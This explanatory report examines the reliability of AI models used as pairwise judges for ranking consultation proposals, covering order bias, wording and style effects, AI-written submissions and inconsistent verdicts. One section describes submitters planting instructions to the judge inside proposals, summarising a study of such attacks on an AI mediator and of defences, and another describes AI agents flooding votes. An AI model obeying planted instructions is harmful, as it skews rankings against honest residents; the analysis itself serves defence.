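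Other recent results look much better. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges, many of them released in 2026, every pair in both orders. The median judge picked the first slot 51.8% of the time when comparing search results and 50.4% when comparing chatbot answers, and no judge exceeded 60%. But these figures measure only a judge's net lean toward one slot, because flipped verdicts in opposite directions cancel out.

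In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) considers position bias negligible in current models. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical texts, and the shares of verdicts for the first and second slots never differed by more than 4 percentage points. But the judges could answer "tie", which is the obvious answer when the texts are identical. On real MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs. Some of those may have been ties in both orders, but the result suggests that a judge with almost no overall preference for either slot can still often change its verdict when the order is swapped.

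The evidence on OpenAI's small models is mixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries. Before trusting any judge, an organiser should test it on a few hundred of the consultation's own pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

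### What a lean does to the ratings

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal proposals 70% of the time. Being shown first then helps a proposal as much as a lead of about 147 Elo points, which also gives a 70% chance of winning.

Now suppose A and B are equally good, but A comes first in 80% of their comparisons. A's win rate is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

which gives it a false lead of about 85 points. More comparisons don't help if the imbalance continues.

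Such an imbalance can easily arise by accident, because a simple program that goes through every pair in a list will put the earlier entry first each time. If all the proposals were equally good, this judge would tend to rank them by date of submission.

Using both orders equally often removes the false lead, because A's win rates of 70% in one slot and 30% in the other average to 50%. But it also shrinks real differences. Suppose A should lead by 100 points, so that an unbiased judge would pick it 64% of the time. The biased judge picks it 81% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. The average is just under 62%, which corresponds to a lead of only 84 points.

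Liu and colleagues derive a general rule for this. Let D be the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second when the proposals are equal. Averaging over both orders multiplies small gaps by about

1 − D²

Here D is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the factor is 0.84. For a judge that picks the first of two equal proposals 90% of the time, it is 0.36. The shrinkage happens because a lean moves the judge's chance of picking a proposal away from 50% in both orders. The curve that turns strength into a chance of winning is steepest at 50%, so quality makes less difference elsewhere on it. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 15 real judges and found that the observed shrinkage was on average within 3% of the prediction.

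If only one judge is voting, the shrinkage affects all gaps in roughly the same way, so it doesn't change the order of the list, but it makes first place look less secure than it is. With several judges, ignoring position can change the order. Liu and colleagues combined 20 judges' verdicts on six chatbots. Claude-v1 came first when they ignored position, but GPT-4 came first when they accounted for it, and the whole order then matched the one from 1,689 human votes.

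### Three remedies

**Random order** needs no extra calls to the model. It removes any systematic advantage, but some proposals will still be shown first more often than others by chance. With ten comparisons each, about 5% of proposals will be shown first eight or more times. On a list as long as New Jersey's, with 1,101 ideas, that is about 60 proposals, each with an expected false lead of 85 points or more under the 70% judge. The organiser can remove most of this luck by showing each proposal first in exactly half of its comparisons. Even then, a proposal might be shown first against strong opponents and second against weak ones, and real gaps between proposals still shrink.

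**Running both orders and counting disagreement as a tie** balances every pair exactly but takes twice as many calls. With a fixed number of calls, each proposal is compared with half as many others, and *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) notes that this may not be the best use of them. Shrinkage also remains. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two orders for Llama 4 Scout, the model's measured sensitivity to quality was 54% of the figure they got by correcting for position.

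In Soumik's tests, this remedy raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, and Soumik advises against swapping on such material. Most of the LLMBar loss would probably disappear in a ranking, however, because of how ties are counted. Soumik's scoring treats a tie as wrong whenever one answer should win, whereas a rating treats it as half a win, the same as the average of one right verdict and one wrong one.

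A better prompt can reduce ties. When Soumik also asked Claude Sonnet 4 for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5% and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. The written reasoning may not have caused the improvement, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges answered without written reasoning.

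**A position term** builds the advantage of the first slot into the Bradley–Terry model. When A comes first,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ)))

and when A comes second, γ changes sign. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) calls this "home advantage", as in football. The software estimates γ along with the strengths, and for the 70% judge it would be about 0.85.

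Zhang and colleagues show why this works when a judge sees the same pair in both orders. The log-odds that A wins are (θ_A − θ_B) + γ in one order and (θ_A − θ_B) − γ in the other, so half their sum is the difference in strength and half their difference is the order bias. Judging the pair in only one order can't separate the two. In a large consultation, though, each proposal appears in many pairs, so one call per pair is usually enough if the order varies across pairs. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the method doesn't extend to biases that depend on the text itself, such as a preference for a certain style, because swapping the order leaves those unchanged.

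A position term removes the false lead and restores the full 100-point gap, usually without a second call. Liu and colleagues fitted models with and without the term to four datasets totalling 65,208 verdicts, and found that it reduced prediction error on unseen questions by 14–23%.

A single γ gives the first slot the same advantage in every comparison, but Shi and colleagues found that the bias varies by task, so it might differ between housing and transport proposals. The term also can't recover information that the judge never supplied. To separate two close proposals equally well, a judge that picks the first slot 70% of the time needs about 19% more comparisons than an unbiased one, and a judge that picks it 99% of the time needs about 25 times as many.

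For most consultations, the best trade-off is probably to balance the order, record it with every verdict and fit a position term. Running both orders on a sample of pairs would then show how often the judge changes its verdict with the order, which γ alone does not measure.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge can also change its verdict when the organiser rewords the question. To measure this, Bellibatlu and colleagues took 880 items and wrote pairs of instructions that differed only in wording. One might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". They ran each version twice so that they could subtract how often the judge changes its verdict even when the wording stays the same.

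Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges marked the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but by only 4.5 points when they chose the better of two chatbot answers, the task most like ranking proposals. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale, since the loss on coherence fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the marks to high or low. These results modestly support pairwise comparison over direct marking, although the two tasks used different texts.

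The averages hide large differences between judges. On the chatbot answers, Gemma 4 31B lost less than half a point from rewording, while Llama 4 Scout lost 13 points. Larger models were not always more stable, at least among the three sizes of Qwen3 that Bellibatlu and colleagues compared.

The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Even with identical instructions, its agreement with itself fell from 96.5% to 88.1% on the chatbot answers and from 99.8% to 68.4% on coherence marks. Either of two differences could be the cause: the harness sent items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not control the model's randomness through it. A consultation that uses agents should therefore test the complete agent, because testing only the underlying model may overstate the agent's reliability.

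All of this applies only to instructions that mean the same thing. Policy Synth's judge looks for the solution that is "more important and practical". Dropping "practical" would change the question, so a good judge should produce a different ranking.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, use rewording to clean the data. To rank language models, they have GPT-5.2 write several variants of each prompt with the same meaning, and a judge compares the models' answers to each variant. The verdicts under one variant form a comparison graph, a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. Huang and colleagues count the short cycles in each graph, discard the graphs with too many, and fit the ranking to the rest. They use either Bradley–Terry or the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry by giving ties their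 own probability.

A consultation could do the same with several wordings of the judge's instructions, each producing its own graph of proposals. But filtering by cycles selects only for consistency, and it could discard a wording that exposed a real conflict, such as one between cost and fairness. It would be safer to use the extra verdicts to fit a separate ranking for each wording and publish how far each proposal moves. If a proposal ranks third under one wording and fortieth under another, the organiser should not shortlist it based on the first ranking alone.

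## How the wording of a proposal sways an AI judge

AI judges should compare proposals on merit, but the way a proposal is written often sways them. Submissions can vary widely in style. For example, one resident might send a single angry sentence about a dangerous junction, while another sends five tidy paragraphs with headings and a reference.

Errors caused by wording are harder to catch than order effects. A judge that always picks the longer text is consistent, so swapping the proposals or repeating the question won't expose the error. To find it, someone has to change one feature of the text while keeping the content the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

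Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran similar tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they repeated the original prompts to allow for ordinary randomness.

The testers edited both the better answer and the worse one. This mattered because a judge that dislikes citations looks more accurate if citations are added only to the worse answer.

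### Length, tone and citations

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often judges picked the edited answer. The 2026 judges are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding added to the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
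| Invented citation added to the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Better answer rewritten in an emotional tone | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |
| Note that most people prefer the worse answer | +17 | 0 | +1 to +9 |

None of this is policy text. The padding and tone tests used maths and science questions, and the others used general questions to chatbots.

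GPT-3.5 rewarded padding and fake citations, while the newer judges penalize both. This is some improvement, but the prompt told every judge to ignore length, so they shouldn't penalize padding either. The newer judges may be right to mark down the citations, which were invented, but the experiment can't show whether they would also penalize a resident for citing a real traffic study.

The emotional rewrites should worry the organisers of a consultation most, because people often write to their city when they are angry or afraid. Lukassen and colleagues used cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions of answers, and newer judges reacted to them far more strongly than GPT-3.5 did. The size of the effect may not carry over to policy proposals, because the two answers to each question differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite may also reduce. Anger is also more unusual in a maths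 answer than in a complaint about a junction.

The effect of length depends on what the extra words contain. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in any of 21 judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers, where extra words often carry extra content. Soumik tested answers padded to nearly three times their original length with no gain in quality. Llama 3.3-70B and both Gemini 2.5 models favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut off partway. An organiser therefore can't assume that a judge will favour either longer or shorter proposals.

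Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, bullets and bold type to the same content in plain prose. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formatted version's share of verdicts was 76 percentage points higher than the plain version's, which would put a formatted proposal about 346 Elo points ahead of an equally good plain one. For GPT-4o, the lead was about 35 Elo points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges with the strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The organiser can easily remove this bias by stripping the formatting before any judge sees the proposals.

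Confident writing is harder to neutralise. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a confident version and a cautious one. The cautious version had about 14 hedging expressions per 1,000 words and the confident version fewer than one. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7 times as often (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Sonnet scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. If equal scores count as half a win for each version, that is a lead of about 120 Elo points.

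The researchers designed the rewrites to preserve the content, but adding or removing a hedge also changes the claim. "This will halve accidents" is a stronger claim than "this might halve accidents", and a proposal arguably deserves more credit for a stronger claim if it is true. A judge usually can't check whether it is, so rewarding confidence penalises submitters who admit what they don't know.

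Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers made no difference they could distinguish from chance. However, all the versions were grammatical and fit for publication, which many crowd submissions are not.

Cheaper AI judges can bring back old biases. Typed decision models return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per verdict as these models. But all eight typed models they tested had position bias, which had nearly disappeared from the 2026 language models, and five were swayed by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer.

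### Proposals written by AI

Many people now use a chatbot to write or polish what they submit, which probably helps them with an AI judge. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

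The closest evidence to policy text comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which used 550 pairs of human and AI essays that made the same main argument in *New York Times* debates. Under three sets of judging instructions, AI judges favoured the AI essay in 89% to 96% of debates. Some of this preference may be deserved, since better writing can make a case clearer. But a preference this strong could easily outweigh a difference in substance between two proposals.

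The judges in that study also favoured common arguments over rare ones. Human essays whose main argument someone else had also made won 62% to 70% of debates. This could hurt the unusual, specific ideas that a city consults its residents to find.

Żatuchin found little sign that judges favour text from their own model in particular. Models chose their own writing only 2 points more often than expected (95% interval −1 to 5), given how attractive each model's text was to all the judges and how much each judge preferred AI text in general. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, concludes that the models share a preference for AI prose.

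Other studies disagree about self-preference, partly because it is hard to separate from quality. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style by having ten models rate selections from a fixed list of story constraints. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found self-preference under a neutral label, except in Claude Sonnet, which marked its own family's text down. Hiding authorship from the judge has no downside, whatever the size of the effect.

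If AI-written proposals win more often, the range of proposals may also change. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from real people. People opposed the regulation in 30% of their claims, and GPT-5-mini did so in 5%. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of claims in people's comments and 0.8% in the AI-written ones, while procedural arguments made up 16% and 60%. AI wrote these comments entirely, so a resident's proposal should change less if they only ask for help with grammar.

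### Rewriting every proposal to one template

An organiser could have a language model rewrite every submission in the same form, such as a problem, an action and an expected cost, in plain prose of similar length. This would remove most differences in formatting and polish, and give everyone the benefit of AI prose. According to Żatuchin's review of the literature, *Beyond the Surface* cut self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style.

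The rewriting can also change the proposals. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a model that added new information to a review when told only to polish it. A model asked to tidy a weak proposal could similarly strengthen it by adding a funding source the resident never mentioned. A template also drops details that don't fit its fields. A summary could reduce the resident's account of nearly losing a child at the junction to "safety concerns", even though that account may be the best evidence on the list.

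Submitters should therefore approve the rewritten version before it enters the ranking. The organiser can also rank a sample of proposals in both original and rewritten form. If a proposal falls 200 places after rewriting, a person should read both versions.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

Chatbot rankings handle style inside the rating formula. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai, the current form of Chatbot Arena, has shown a style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The formula adds a term to Bradley–Terry for each feature. For length, with x as the length of each text,

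P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ(x_A − x_B))))

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this method to about 127,000 French votes on chatbots, all cast by people. Adjusting for formatting, length and vocabulary moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. But the adjusted ranking was not demonstrably closer to the models' results on other benchmarks. A longer answer may also win because it is more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

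A more basic problem is that the method cannot separate a policy proposal's strength from the effect of its length. A chatbot writes answers of varying length, so the software can compare the same chatbot's results at different lengths, but a proposal has only one text and one length. In the formula, its strength and length always appear together, as θ_A + γx_A. Raising γ and lowering the strengths of the long proposals to match leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so collecting more verdicts would not help.

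Software that penalizes extreme strengths will still give an estimate of γ, but the estimate depends on whether the better proposals are also longer. If careful submitters write longer, better proposals, adjusting for length will treat some of that quality as an effect of length and score their proposals too low.

Separating length from merit requires an experiment. The organiser can write a short and a long version of each proposal in a sample, keeping the content the same, and compare both versions against the same opponents. If the short versions win 50% of their comparisons and the long ones 60%, the extra length adds about 70 Elo points. The organiser can then adjust the scores on the whole list for length, assuming that length helps all proposals about equally. Estimating the effect of position doesn't require such an experiment, because the same proposal can appear in either slot.

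### Submitters who write for the judge

A submitter can also exploit an AI judge's preferences deliberately. They can ask a chatbot for 20 versions of a proposal, have another model pick the best one, and submit that. If models prefer similar wording, as Żatuchin's analysis suggests, this can work even if the submitter doesn't know which judge the city uses.

A submitter can also plant instructions to the judge inside the proposal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this on a related task, using 62 policy questions from a British deliberation experiment. An AI mediator read the opinions of a group, usually about five people, and wrote a consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion with a planted instruction and checked whether the statement changed sides. The test covered seven small models and counted only cases where the mediator had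 reflected the majority correctly before the attack.

The attacks worked best when the group had no clear majority. Instructions to support the policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of those that had opposed it. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false authority or made-up statistics. For nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

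Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that deleted suspicious opinions cut the failure rate from 57.9% to 47.7%. Reducing each opinion to a stance and a few bullet points brought it to 41.6%, and training the model to count the stances before writing brought it to 20.2%. The defended model also changed the stance of about 15% of statements that nobody had attacked.

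The detector caught more than 99% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, but removed less than a fifth of the failures. Most of the remaining failures probably occurred because the model had difficulty counting opinions. A pairwise judge doesn't have to count opinions, so a detector might help it more. However, Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can practise against any published detector. The experiment also covered only instructions that a human could read.

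An instruction in a proposal that succeeds in swaying the AI judge could do more damage in a tournament than in a single discussion, because it appears in every comparison that includes the proposal. Sending flagged proposals to a person would be safer than deleting them automatically, since a resident might innocently quote an instruction or write like a computer manual.

### Flooding the vote or the list

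Salganik and Levy argue that pairwise voting resists gaming because clicking through other people's ideas takes effort. When 1,101 proposals are paired at random, a given proposal appears in about one pair in 550.

Suppose a proposal has won 50 of 100 honest comparisons and its author wants to add 100 fake wins, which would raise its win rate to 75% and its rating by about 190 Elo points. This would take roughly 55,000 votes, or about 150 hours for a person spending ten seconds on each. An AI agent could cast them with no human effort, and could judge all the other pairs sensibly to avoid suspicion. The votes would cost around $80 at about $1.50 per 1,000 verdicts, the median for the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

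Random pairing alone therefore no longer protects an open vote. The organiser needs to verify that raters are separate people and limit each rater's influence. Giving all raters equal weight would work better than capping the number of answers, because it preserves the extra information that enthusiastic volunteers provide.

If the organiser runs all the judges, outsiders can't cast extra votes, but they can still submit many versions of the same proposal. Suppose someone submits 50 differently worded versions of an average proposal, and each is compared ten times with average opponents. Even if the judge is perfectly fair and picks each version half the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one version wins eight or more comparisons, a record that suggests a proposal about 240 points stronger than average. Removing near-duplicates helps, but a language model can easily disguise them.

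A second round protects better against this kind of luck. The organiser takes the top 50 or so proposals, discards their earlier verdicts, and runs a few hundred new comparisons for each. Versions that got there by chance will usually drop in the ranking. People still have to read the shortlist, because versions that got there because the judge favours their wording will win again.

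## Cycles and reversals: how much inconsistency harms the ranking

An AI judge can contradict itself by giving verdicts that form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) or by reversing a verdict when it sees the same pair again. The final list shows neither problem, because Bradley–Terry turns almost any set of verdicts into a ranking, and Elo ranks even three proposals that form a cycle. An organiser therefore has to measure the contradictions separately and work out how much worse they make the ranking.

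### Counting cycles

Kendall and Babington Smith introduced the standard measure in 1940. Their *coefficient of consistency*, written ζ (zeta), compares the number of cycles with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − cycles / maximum possible cycles

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The number of wins is enough to calculate it. Suppose five proposals all meet each other once, with no ties, and finish with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Five proposals make 10 sets of three. In a set without a cycle, exactly one proposal beats both of the others, while in a cycle none does. A proposal with three wins beats both of the others in 3 sets, a proposal with two wins does so in 1 set, and a proposal with one win never does. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 sets with a clear winner, so the other 3 are cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give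 the general formula for n proposals, where s is each proposal's number of wins:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

When every pair of n proposals is compared once without ties, the maximum number of circular triads (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Kendall's coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 minus the observed number of circular triads divided by that maximum. Five proposals can produce at most 5 circular triads, so a judge who produces 3 has ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

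A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would do better than this on average. Three tosses among three proposals produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so five proposals would have 2.5 cycles on average and ζ would average 0.5. With 30 proposals this average drops to about 0.09, and it approaches 0 as the list grows. ζ therefore means little for a handful of proposals. On a long list it is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of sets of three that are cycles, so a ζ of 0.8 means that about 5% of sets are cycles.

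If only some pairs have been compared, the organiser can still estimate ζ from the sets of three proposals in which all three pairs have been. Comparing a random 40% of pairs completes 6.4% of the sets, which is plenty on a long list. But a list of 1,101 proposals with ten comparisons each would have only about 170 complete sets out of more than 200 million. It is better to take a representative sample of 30 proposals and compare every pair, as Pokharel and colleagues recommend. This takes 435 comparisons and gives 4,060 complete sets.

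Cycles depend on how close the proposals are as well as on the judge, so a low ζ doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. If a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, three equal proposals will form a cycle 25% of the time. The figure falls to about 20% if they are spaced 100 Elo points apart, and to 1.6% at 400 points. A good judge can therefore get a lower ζ on a list of similar proposals than a poor judge gets on a varied one. ζ is useful for comparing judges on the same proposals, but not for comparing lists.

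### Most contradictions involve ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) had two OpenAI models that are now well out of date, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare chatbots' answers to the same instructions. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, averaged the judge's preference, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They then checked how often the verdicts on three answers contradicted each other. The table also shows the results without the tie rule, where every contradiction is a true cycle.

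| The three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Worst far behind, other two close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when all three chatbots were close as when they were far apart. But most of the contradictions involved ties. For example, a judge might call A and B a tie, B and C a tie, and then prefer A to C. This is reasonable for a judge that can't detect small differences, because two small differences can add up to one it can detect.

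GPT-3.5-Turbo had few true cycles even though it was a poor judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that averaging the results from both orders cancelled the position bias and left other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which don't produce cycles.

Position bias was also involved in nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. When it judged three closely matched chatbots, 67 of its 68 contradictions were on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed at least one preference. Xu and colleagues think that some contradictions arise because the judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, but that would be needed to explain only one of these 68. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17–44%. Asking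 it to reason in writing first made its preferences more stable under swapping but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also traced most contradictions to ties. Their standard procedure ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Their remedy adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to a win, a tie and a loss across both orders, then picks the outcome with the highest total. If the judge is 90% sure of A in one order and 55% sure of B in the other, A wins instead of tying.

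With GPT-4o as the judge, this reduced the share of sets of five answers that contained a contradiction from 24.3% to 6.0%. With Llama 3.1-70B, the share fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama. These gains probably overstate the benefit to a ranking, because the accuracy score, like Soumik's, counts ties as wrong.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found no true cycles when six small models compared school texts in both orders. Nearly all the contradictions consisted of two ties and a win. Other studies report more cycles. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, but these rates are higher because it excludes sets where the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. An organiser who reads that a judge produces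 few cycles should check how the researchers handled ties and whether they compared each pair in both orders.

### Repairing the cycles does little for the ranking

If cycles did serious damage, removing them should bring a ranking closer to people's. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested this with four models that judged the coherence of summaries. For each of 30 documents, each model compared every pair of eight summaries written by different systems. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed cycles, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. On its worst document, Mistral Small had cycles in 30% of sets, more than random choices would produce on average.

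Gupta and Kumar then replaced the win-rate ranking of the eight systems with the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts. Measured against the human ranking, the new order corrected one pair of systems for Llama 3.1-70B, got one more pair wrong for GPT-4o-mini, and made no difference for the other two judges. This result gives little support for discarding verdicts because they form cycles.

Mistral Small's results also show that a high ζ doesn't guarantee agreement with human judges. Its 4.1% cycle rate corresponds to an average ζ of about 0.89, but its ranking of the systems had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking. That correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only eight systems, but an organiser who checked only for cycles would not have noticed the disagreement.

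Xu and colleagues improved a ranking by changing which pairs the judge compared. The leaderboard they studied ranks chatbots by their win rate against one fixed opponent. They instead ran a round-robin among 20 chatbots and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. With both methods adjusted for length, this raised Kendall's τ with a human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863 and Spearman's ρ from 0.950 to 0.964. Chatbot pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Some of that gain may have come simply from having 19 opponents instead of one. Either way, a consultation shouldn't rank its proposals by comparing them all with a single reference proposal.

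Once Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 chatbots. A consultation can't average this way, because a proposal has only one text, while each chatbot had written hundreds of answers.

### Verdicts that weigh one value against another

Policy proposals often pit one value against another, such as liberty against safety, and comparing them may be harder for a judge than comparing summaries. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not harming others physically. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

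Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single order of the seven principles, and only 8 did when the model also had to give at least 90% probability to the choice that fitted the order. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the looser test and 6 the stricter one. Reversing the order of presentation changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one, Grok moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

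Averaging each model's choices gave a neat order for four of the five models, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of them, that order matched none of the model's individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it illusory. Their warning applies to consultations because a rating formula also averages verdicts and always produces a neat list.

"Illusory" is too strong, though. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and two rankings don't match if even one pair of neighbours is swapped. If position bias distorts every individual set, an average over both presentation orders may reflect the model's judgments better than any one set. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent than they would be in a real consultation.

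### Housing and emergency triage

Pokharel and colleagues measured both cycles and repeatability on two tasks where a wrong place in the ranking could do real harm. The first task used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homeless services in St. Louis. An AI judge read two households' questionnaires and decided which household was more vulnerable, meaning more likely to need homeless services again within two years. The second task used triage notes for 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The judge read two patients' notes and decided which patient staff should see first.

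The judges were three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers had each judge compare a random 40% of pairs, ranked everyone, and then repeated this with a new random 40%. In the table, the first number is ζ and the second is Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
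|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Emergency triage | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ on every task, but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable. The pattern was the same for the single adults, except that DeepSeek had the lowest ζ there. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since each τ compares just two runs and the three triage figures are almost identical. The difference on families is more convincing. About 5% of Qwen's sets were cycles, compared with about 3% of Llama's, yet Qwen's two rankings disagreed on only 3.5% of pairs, while Llama's disagreed on 6%.

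A judge can avoid cycles and still produce unstable rankings, or produce many cycles and still give a stable ranking. At the extreme, a judge that invented a random order at the start of each run and followed it in every verdict would never produce a cycle, but its rankings in different runs would be unrelated. If a judge instead used a fixed list of verdicts full of cycles, it would produce the same ranking every time it compared the same pairs.

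Repeatability also depends on how many comparisons the judge makes, while the expected share of cycles doesn't. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge with a ζ of about 0.86 on 30 items. When each run covered 20% of the pairs, the correlation between two rankings was about 0.55. As the runs covered more pairs, the correlation rose steadily, while the average estimate of ζ stayed the same. In their simulations, win rate, Bradley–Terry and a Markov chain method were about equally accurate at any given ζ.

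The researchers also found that the share of cycles stayed flat as they added people to the list. They take this as evidence that AI judges don't behave like the Bradley–Terry model. In their version of the model, all neighbours in the ranking are the same distance apart, and the share of cycles falls in proportion to 1/n² because cycles come almost entirely from near neighbours. Doubling a long list roughly doubles the number of sets of three near neighbours but multiplies the total number of sets of three by about eight.

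The flat line doesn't support this conclusion, because the researchers created the shorter lists by sampling at random from the full one. Picking three people at random from a random sample is the same as picking three at random from the full list, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every length, whatever the judge does. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would also have produced a flat line.

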